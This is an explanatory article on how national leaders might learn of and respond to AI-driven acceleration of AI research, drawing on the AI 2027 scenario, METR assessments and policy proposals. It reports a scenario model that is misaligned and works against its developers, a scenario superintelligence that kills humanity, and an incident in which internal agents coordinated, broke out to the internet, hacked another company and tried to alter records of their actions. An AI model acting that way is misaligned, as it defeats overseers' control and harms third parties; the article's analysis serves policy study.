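# How US and Chinese leaders react to advanced AI in intelligence-explosion scenarios

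## What an intelligence explosion is, and where national leaders enter it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research, so each generation of systems speeds up development of the next. In the 1950s and 1960s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines. Since 2025, forecasters have published detailed scenarios of how such a period might unfold in the United States and China, so they have had to decide what presidents and party leaders would do. A government can take over an AI company, sabotage one in a rival country, or agree with the rival to slow down. Its choice affects when superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) arrives and who controls it.

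### How AI could speed up AI research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces still better systems. The loop runs fastest in software, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. If expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's existing chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

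Whether progress then accelerates depends on a contest between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues write it as an equation in which A stands for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour E grows in proportion to software quality A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten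 times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at the original pace takes about five weeks.

The data behind this calculation are thin. In two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The estimates also come from years in which the supply of chips grew quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have depended on the added hardware. The equation also leaves out three other limits that could slow progress: experiments need chips, some tasks may resist automation, and a big training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on chips mixed and the evidence on the other two limits indirect or missing. They conclude only that a coherent path to an intelligence explosion exists and fits what researchers know so far.

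### The progress multiplier

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Its leading companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China, are fictional. *AI 2027* tracks the loop with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes in one week the progress that would otherwise take a week and a half.

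| Date in *AI 2027* | OpenBrain's multiplier | What its AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 assists human researchers |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at research engineering |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 writes code better than any human |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to add |
| August 2027 | 25 | AIs plainly dominate AI research |
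| September 2027 | 50 | One copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human |

The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growth in chips, which continues at its normal rate, so the tenfold multiplier of June 2027 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The multiplier is also a relative speed and doesn't imply that progress will continue. If the cost of training a given model halved every year and the multiplier jumped to 100, the cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research ran into its limits.

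Those limits come largely from compute, the stock of specialised chips available for training and running AI, which analysts often count in H100-equivalents (the power of one Nvidia H100 chip). In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed, but they yield a multiplier of only 50 because experiments have to wait for chips. The two countries also differ most in compute. In August 2027 OpenBrain alone has 20% of the world's AI compute and American companies together have 70%, while China has 10%.

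A country short of chips can still steal a model. A trained AI is stored as a file of learned numbers, called its weights, and whoever copies that file has the model. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2's weights take up about three terabytes, and Chinese agents get them out of the datacentre in under two hours. But China still needs chips to run the stolen model, and DeepCent progresses at about half OpenBrain's pace with it.

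A project's lead is the time the trailing project would need to match what the leading one has now. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind, and its own multiplier has reached 10, so those two months represent about twenty months of algorithmic research at its unaided speed. As multipliers rise, the same lead in calendar time means a larger gap in capability, and a president who hears "two months" may not realise how large the gap is.

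### Where acceleration stood in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI was already doing much of the work at the leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August the figure was 26%.

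METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The public can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

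METR measured models' overall capabilities, while *AI 2027* counts only algorithmic progress, so a doubling of overall progress does not equal a multiplier of 2 in the scenario. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that if software is responsible for the doubling, algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast, and researchers would need to work perhaps ten times as fast to sustain it. That puts Anthropic somewhere between the scenario's entries for early 2026 and January 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, similarly calculates that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Early in the year, though, the same group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had found the world moving at roughly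 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. Lifland and colleagues now think a company will probably have an AI that could replace its whole human research staff at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

The main dispute is over what causes the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once those chips are counted. The dispute also matters to governments, because the more the acceleration depends on research compute, the more a limit on that compute would slow it.

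### What a scenario is for

*AI 2027* follows a single path month by month. Each period was written as what seemed to follow from the one before, and when the draft reached an ending, it was scrapped and the process began again. The scenario draws on comments from more than a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, companies or AIs. Writing this way requires specific assumptions where a general argument can stay vague, such as who knows about the new model by a certain date, how many chips the rival owns, and what the President's advisers recommend. Critics can then identify which step seems wrong.

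AI 2027 as a whole is much less likely to happen than any one of its steps. It aims at predictive accuracy and offers a best guess, but it calls itself "one of many possible futures". The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. So the scenario doesn't give a probability for a specific event, such as a theft of model weights in February 2027. It isn't meant as advice either, and the forecasters write that they "do not endorse many of the choices" in either of its branches. Other groups cover more possibilities in less detail. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels set out five scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and how few organisations develop it.

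In the story, OpenBrain spends 2026 building AIs that help with AI research, while China's General Secretary, worried about falling behind, starts to pool the country's researchers and chips around DeepCent. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in-house, and only a small group of officials knows what they can do. By August the White House is focused on winning the race. In September OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend, and evidence that it is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and the government joins the company's managers on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with DeepCent two months behind. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and a superintelligence that has won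 the government's trust kills all humans. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a weaker model, outside researchers help it build AIs that people can monitor, and the resulting superintelligence obeys the committee and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart.

At least one national leader, Vice President JD Vance, has read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, who describe it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it the American and Chinese governments agree to hold back AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls it a wish list. Its presidents therefore behave as the authors would like, within what they consider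 plausible enough to aim for, and this isn't evidence of how the authors expect real presidents to behave.

### From a leader's knowledge to the pace of progress

In both works political leaders affect the technology through a chain of five steps.

1. A leader learns what the newest AI can do, through a briefing, a spy, a leak or a product on sale.
2. The leader judges what that means. The same model can look like a source of growth, a weapon or a danger to its owner.
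3. The leader chooses an instrument, such as a new contract term, a seizure of datacentres, a cyberattack or an offer of talks.
4. The rival government reacts to the move, or to what it believes the move to be.
5. Compute, weights or research time shift between the projects, and AI progress speeds up or slows down. Both leaders then have something new to learn.

The theft in *AI 2027* involves all five. OpenBrain detects a strange data transfer and tells the White House, where officials recognise it as the work of a state and see it as confirmation of an arms race. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China already has 40% of its AI compute in a heavily protected zone. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent rushes to get the stolen model running to speed up its own research. Earlier that month, the President had considered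 nationalising OpenBrain but settled for stricter security terms in its contract, which came too late to prevent the theft.

The step of judging is easy to overlook. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A objected that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 leaders will think about AI much as AI safety researchers do, as a race to superintelligence tied to the rivalry with China. The commenter argued that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues. If that is right, a president could get an accurate briefing and still see no reason to call Beijing.

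The two endings of *AI 2027* start from the same Agent-4, the same inconclusive evidence against it and the same two-month lead, but diverge because of what a handful of officials and executives decide. Its authors first wrote the race ending as the course they found most plausible, then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending therefore also includes successful alignment research, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the decision to slow down. That decision gives the research more time but cannot guarantee that it succeeds. Plan A likewise deliberately includes the government action that causes its ten-year delay.

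Speed makes these decisions harder, because people do not deliberate faster as the technology speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". At OpenBrain's multiplier in September 2027, about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress happens while a government takes a month to decide. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare their measures beforehand and put them into effect as the evidence comes in.

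## How leaders find out what the AI can do, and whether they find out in time

In *AI 2027*, the US government always knows something about what OpenBrain is building. Some officials know about Agent-2 from the start, and the President gets briefings. But the knowledge takes nine months to spread from a few dozen officials to Congress, and in that time OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises from 3 to 50.

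### Who learns what, and when

In January 2027 OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research and limits knowledge of the model's full abilities to a "silo" of 200 of its people and 50 government officials. Fifteen of the officials come from the White House. The Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, have ten each, and the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, has five. The silo includes nobody from Congress. Chinese spies inside the company also know, so Beijing learns about Agent-2 at roughly the same time as Washington.

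In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which it regards as the only body able to stop it, and it thinks the White House might find out anyway and be displeased. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at the same time. After the briefing, AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The scenario doesn't describe similar interest in Agent-2 tripling the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, although that matters more for what happens next.

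By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. They agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) is probably imminent, but they disagree about what will follow. OpenBrain has no plans to release its best models, so officials don't expect job losses for some time and focus on security in the meantime.

The public gets its first real look in July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of the model it uses in-house. Outside evaluators, who have had the model for only a week, find that it could help amateurs make a biological weapon if someone retrained it on the right data. People can now see that AI has improved enormously, but they argue about what this means, and they still can't see the systems doing the research.

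In August "the reality of the intelligence explosion hits the White House". Officials could easily dismiss a doubling or tripling of research speed as the equivalent of hiring good assistants, but they can't ignore a multiplier of 25. They begin to ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. The President wonders whether the AIs are really on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient.

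OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence against Agent-4 in September and circulates a memo about it inside the company. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public first learns of Agent-4. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers, and one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments realise that the US had been showing them glimpses of obsolete models to placate them. The White House was already nervous, but it puts government representatives on a committee that helps run the company only after the leak. The safety researchers then make their case to that committee in person, about a month after they first made it to their managers.

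### Why the news travels slowly

Most of the delay begins with internal deployment, a company's use of its own AI, often before the public or the government has seen it. A model that stays in-house has no launch and no customers, so nobody outside the company gets a chance to test it. OpenBrain holds Agent-2 back because the model is still improving quickly and is worth more as a researcher than as a product. As research accelerates, the public's impression of AI falls further behind the best systems. Britain doesn't find out about Agent-3, even though OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the UK's AI Safety Institute before deployment. The company counts only external deployment, so it doesn't have to share a model that it doesn't release.

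Real reporting rules have a similar gap. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its AI research without outsiders noticing. They find that existing mandatory frameworks, such as California's and New York's frontier AI laws, either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but each chooses what to count.

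OpenBrain also keeps secrets deliberately. Safety researchers had long called automated AI research the most dangerous capability, mainly because a company could use it internally and leave everyone else unable to follow. OpenBrain cites the same danger as a reason to tell the public nothing. In May 2027 its defence contract begins to require security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. The tighter security is meant to keep secrets from China, but it also removes some of the people most likely to warn the US government.

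Leaders may have the facts about AI progress and still not believe them. In *AI 2027*, people are already using the word "superintelligence" by May, but most academics, politicians and government employees still underestimate the pace of progress. This is partly because they lack access to the facts and partly because the idea sounds like science fiction. Even the White House, which has better information than almost anyone, is repeatedly surprised during the year.

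Other events also compete for a president's time. In the scenario, AI is never higher than the president's second priority because a current crisis, perhaps a war in the Middle East or a domestic upheaval, always comes first. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) shows how often crises have disrupted real presidents' plans. The September 11 attacks overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind such events, but they mostly failed to plan for the worst versions and had to improvise.

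*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which predates *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which a company's previous model made AI research two to three times as fast and its new one appears to make it ten times as fast. Some national security officials know what an intelligence explosion is and take the idea seriously, but they rank it below other threats, such as China and AI-enabled weapons. A few of the company's employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would listen.

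### What a delay costs

The progress multiplier gives a simple way to estimate what happens while a government makes up its mind:

years of algorithmic progress = weeks taken × multiplier ÷ 52

A "year" here means the progress the company's researchers would make in a year without AI help. Suppose a president needs six weeks to hear the evidence, consult advisers and decide.

| OpenBrain's multiplier | Algorithmic progress in six weeks | Overall progress in six weeks |
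|---|---|---|
| 3 (January 2027) | 0.35 years | 0.23 years |
| 25 (August 2027) | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 50 (September 2027) | 5.8 years | 2.9 years |

The last column accounts for the half of AI progress that *AI 2027* attributes to compute, which continues at its normal speed. Overall progress is therefore (multiplier + 1) ÷ 2 times as fast as usual, so at high multipliers the effect of a delay is about half what the simple formula gives.

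The same arithmetic works for the whole period in which the news spreads, if we assume that each multiplier in the scenario holds until the next one given. OpenBrain makes nearly three years of algorithmic progress between the start of February, when officials get their briefing, and the start of August, when the White House grasps what is happening. By the start of October, when Congress and the public are about to learn of Agent-4, the total exceeds nine years, with more than two-thirds of it made in August and September.

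These figures are rough and could be too low or too high. The formula treats the multiplier as constant, but if it climbed steadily from 25 to 50 during a six-week decision, 4.3 years of progress would occur in that time instead of 2.9. Research may also run into limits. *AI 2027* projects that Agent-4 will approach the limits of its own design soon after September, after which a high multiplier would produce less progress than the formula predicts. The formula also doesn't measure whether a delay is harmful. While an American president hesitates, OpenBrain may extend its lead over DeepCent, which some advisers would count as a benefit, and the president would have six more weeks of evidence to base the decision on.

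Delay does the least harm when the case for acting is hardest to see. At a multiplier of 3, about four months' worth of algorithmic progress happens in six weeks. A government can tolerate a delay of that size, but officials at that stage can still regard the AI as a good assistant. By the time the multiplier reaches 25, they no longer need persuading, but several years' worth of progress would happen during an ordinary policy review. A government that waits until the evidence is overwhelming will therefore have to decide far faster than governments usually do.

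### Whether governments will notice in time

Forecasters disagree about when Washington will react. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. That leaves about a year between alarm and action. If AI made algorithmic progress 3 times faster, three years' worth of progress would happen in that year, or 25 years' worth if AI made it 25 times faster and research didn't reach its limits first.

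Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, reports meeting many people in AI alignment who are certain that the government won't intervene in time to matter, and others equally certain that it will. Herd thinks neither group is justified in its certainty. Herd argues that governments won't be totally surprised, because AI is improving fairly steadily, each advance gives officials more to react to, and people pay attention to what might kill them or make them rich. National security staff, whose job is to watch the balance of power, will probably notice before elected politicians do and alert them.

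Herd also points out that a government can start monitoring AI companies long before it passes a law. A couple of officials could visit each leading company and ask, politely and unofficially, to follow its progress. The companies would have reason to cooperate, since existing laws on exporting military technology are broad enough to make refusing risky. This monitoring needs no decision by the President, so it could start while most of Washington remains sceptical.

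Herd expects governments to seek control of AGI to the extent that officials believe in its potential, but it is unclear whether they will believe in it early enough to limit the number of AGI projects. The US has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missile technology moderately, but it tried and failed to control cryptography. Herd, who disclaims any expertise in government or law, thinks a company could escape a determined government only if AI improved very fast. *AI 2027* describes AI improving that fast, so Herd's argument offers less reassurance in that scenario.

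The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, is more pessimistic. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (MIRI, 2025), it says that policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their AIs under control, while people in the industry often say that regulation will fix things. An AI policy adviser told MIRI in June 2025 that members of Congress, with some important exceptions, generally didn't seem to believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence. Some politicians who talk about winning the AI race may therefore mean building better chatbots rather than superintelligence.

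This is one unnamed adviser's impression from before the events of 2026, but it points to a weakness in Herd's argument. Herd counts on evidence to change minds, but members of Congress had already heard the companies state their aim openly and had discounted it. Politicians who take such statements for marketing may discount the next one too. A demonstration of a capability by someone other than its seller would probably persuade them.

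Part of the disagreement comes from treating the government as one mind. In a forum discussion of *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a piece about the Biden administration's thinking, one commenter insisted that the government plainly knew nothing, because otherwise it would have nationalised or banned the technology at once. Another replied that "the government" is too large and incoherent to know or not know anything so complicated, although some individuals and teams inside it surely understand it. *AI 2027* fits the second view. Fifty officials know about Agent-2 in January, but six months after the February briefing the administration is only starting to draw up contingency plans. Forecasters who ask whether "the government" will notice should therefore say which officials they mean and whether those officials can get a decision from the President.

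### What outsiders could see in 2025 and 2026

Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*, so the idea of an intelligence explosion had reached the White House well before there was any proof of one. No public evidence connects his reading to a change of policy. In July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027* was published, Axios wrote that the Trump administration had just come around to the idea of AI safety.

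By then Anthropic's Mythos model had given Washington a more concrete reason for concern. It was good enough at finding software flaws to alarm officials, and in June the government issued an order on Anthropic's models. Officials also focus on hacking in the February briefing in *AI 2027*. They can judge the danger of a hacking tool without a view on whether AI will soon do its own research. The reaction to Mythos is therefore good evidence that governments respond to a capability they recognise as a weapon, but weaker evidence that they would respond to faster research inside a company.

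Specialists had trouble measuring the new models too. Before Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't use the tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on weaknesses seen elsewhere, such as poor choices about what to prioritise in open-ended research. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A president who asked for an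 independent opinion would have received one based largely on the company's own information.

Anthropic's published risk reports gave outsiders another view of its research, and METR found problems with two of them. METR (2026) judged in May that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR considered too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much. It also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

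*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was defensible because the central estimate was below two, but readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its research speed than its own staff did.

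METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic's August report that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out sixteen weeks after that date. If algorithmic progress was two to three times as fast as before, as Cotra estimated, then seven to eleven months' worth of progress at the earlier speed took place between the possible crossing and the first public notice of it. At OpenBrain's multiplier in September 2027, about fifteen years' worth would have taken place during a delay of that length.

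METR's larger assessment of Anthropic, published the same day, shows how much an outside group can learn when a company cooperates. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on site and took no payment. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They could study performance data for unreleased models, but Lorica notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems.

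The public received much less. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it justified its cuts as protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers", as METR quotes it. OpenBrain gives a similar reason for its silence in *AI 2027*, and the reason has some merit, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help a rival do the same. But the agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, a safeguard that OpenBrain's arrangements lack. On the day of publication, AP (2026) also reported the conclusion that the pace of research had doubled. So an official in Washington could learn from the news that research had accelerated, but couldn't use the published evidence to check why or to judge how long the acceleration would last.

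Three weeks later, a press report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), described the models themselves, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on the market, which had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

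This is the nearest real counterpart to the leak in *AI 2027*, though it rests on anonymous accounts, whereas the scenario's whistleblower supplies a memo with specific findings. It also came much earlier in the acceleration. The public in the scenario learns of Agent-4 at a multiplier of 50, while real newspapers were describing unreleased models when overall progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If the companies did reserve their best models for themselves, outsiders would have less early warning, because they would lose the product releases they can now test.

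Besides leaks, news about internal models came from company demonstrations and from incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had demonstrated what some of their models could do. Mills recalls that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents some hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information and tried to alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026. It was hard to keep quiet because the victim was another company, but a model that only speeds up research has no victim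 who might report it.

On this evidence, the outright secrecy in *AI 2027* looks exaggerated for 2026. By the end of November, anyone in Washington who followed the news knew that AI was speeding up AI research and that the companies had stronger models than the ones they sold. Aschenbrenner's date for the change of mood looks fairly accurate. MIRI's worry still applies in a narrower form, because public reports of an acceleration don't show that a president or a majority in Congress has understood it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might convince a sceptic.

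### Ways to find out sooner

Several proposals would give the government its own sources of information about AI companies. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with employees at frontier AI developers, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, including the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. They would also consider having an independent body evaluate a model before the company uses it internally. In *AI 2027*, the lack of such an evaluation keeps Britain uninformed.

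Each measure would shorten a different delay. OpenBrain's safety researchers have their evidence in September 2027, and the public learns of it in October. At a multiplier of 50, that month brings about four years of algorithmic progress. A hotline that the researchers knew and trusted might have eliminated most of the delay. Resident inspectors would help leaders learn what companies redact. An inspector with a security clearance could read what Anthropic withheld from the public and brief the President on it without giving the details to rival developers.

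Better information wouldn't be enough in *AI 2027*, though, because fifteen White House officials already know about Agent-2 in January but have no plan that says when to act. Wasil and colleagues propose an AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, along with written plans for specific scenarios, regular drills, and "triggers" that put a plan into effect. If the administration had agreed beforehand to reconsider its policy when AI made research four times as fast, it would have had to do so in March 2027, five months before the White House grasped the situation on its own. OpenBrain made 2.7 years of algorithmic progress in those five months.

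Such a trigger needs a number that people accept, and research speed is hard to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a company that wanted to stay below a limit of 2 could have chosen a defensible method that gave a lower figure. Anthropic's August report shows how much the wording matters when the true figure is close to the threshold. Using several indicators would make the threshold harder to dismiss, and an auditor could check the figures that the company now calculates itself.

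Governments could also misuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed rules might let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. A trigger that only requires the President to hear the evidence and decide carries less of that risk than one that stops research automatically, but it saves less time.

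## How a US president could take control of AI companies

A president who accepts the evidence about an AI company still needs a lawful way to act on it. *AI 2027* depicts soft nationalization, in which the government controls private AI projects through contracts, oversight boards and legal powers. The President never takes ownership of OpenBrain. Soft nationalization starts with an ordinary defence contract in late 2026. A year later, in one of the scenario's two endings, the government closes the AGI projects of five other companies and moves most of their chips to OpenBrain.

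### From a contract to control of the chips

The Department of Defense first hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. It uses an "other transaction" agreement, a contract that avoids many normal procurement rules, and gives the work a DX rating, which puts it ahead of other orders. The forecasters chose this arrangement to be concrete and aren't confident that it is the most likely one. But the plot depends on some contract, because the government keeps adding terms to it.

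| Date in the scenario | What the government does | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Buys OpenBrain's services for defence | Contract |
| February 2027 | Adds security rules, then puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team | New contract terms |
| May 2027 | Requires security clearances within two months for anyone working on the models | New contract terms |
| August 2027 | Wiretaps employees and orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further | Not specified |
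| October 2027 | Puts officials on an Oversight Committee that helps run the company | Amended contract |
| November 2027, slowdown ending only | Closes rivals' AGI projects and moves most of their compute to OpenBrain | Defense Production Act, with the rivals' consent |

OpenBrain accepts the new terms partly because the White House can cut red tape, help protect the company from spies, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. In July 2027, the trailing American companies ask for regulation to hold OpenBrain back, but the President sides with OpenBrain.

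Automation also makes the company easier to control. Besides the AI safety sympathisers, the clearance rule pushes out some non-Americans and people with suspect political views. Most technology companies would struggle without such people, but AI already does so much of OpenBrain's work that losing them does it relatively little harm. The rule misses one spy, who keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing until the wiretaps in August.

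### Why the President waits and then steps in

In February 2027 a staffer gives the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. Cabinet officials think nationalization is premature, and the President defers to advisers from the technology industry, who warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". These advisers have an obvious interest in the decision, but their warning is reasonable, because OpenBrain got ahead of China as a private company and nobody knows whether it would stay ahead under government management.

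By October the President has three reasons to tighten control over OpenBrain. Agent-4 may be misaligned, the company is becoming very powerful and may have aims that differ from the country's, and people fear for their jobs. The leaked memo turns all three into a political emergency. OpenBrain was already unpopular in July, before the leak, when 25% of Americans approved of it and 60% disapproved.

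The White House still does not take over OpenBrain. It considers replacing the company's CEO with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest intensely. *AI 2027* doesn't explain why the protests succeed, given that most of the company's human researchers have been unable to contribute usefully since June. The administration then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight. This lets the President respond quickly to public anger without taking full responsibility for running the company.

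### The Oversight Committee's vote

OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees share the new committee's ten votes. The committee's first big decision is whether to stop using Agent-4 inside the company. The worried researchers argue that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up the lead over DeepCent. The CEO pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise that gives Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

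The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. If the same ten people vote in both endings, only two need to vote differently. The scenario doesn't specify how the officials voted, so it gives no reason to think they would be more cautious than the executives. The officials may well be less able to judge the evidence, because they have only just joined the committee and rely on the company's staff to explain it.

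A different design might make the outcome depend less on chance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. Before each new stage, the project would have to make the case that continuing is safe. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and researchers who disagreed with a decision could file a complaint through a formal dissent process, which would have to resolve it.

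The requirement for a positive case for safety would probably have mattered most at OpenBrain. Its safety team has to convince the committee that Agent-4 is dangerous, so inconclusive evidence favours carrying on. If the executives had to show that Agent-4 was safe, the same evidence would favour stopping. The rule would still work only if the board could recognise a bad safety case and the president was willing to accept the delay.

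### What the extra compute is worth

In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to take the trailing companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, which is from twice DeepCent's 10% share to five times.

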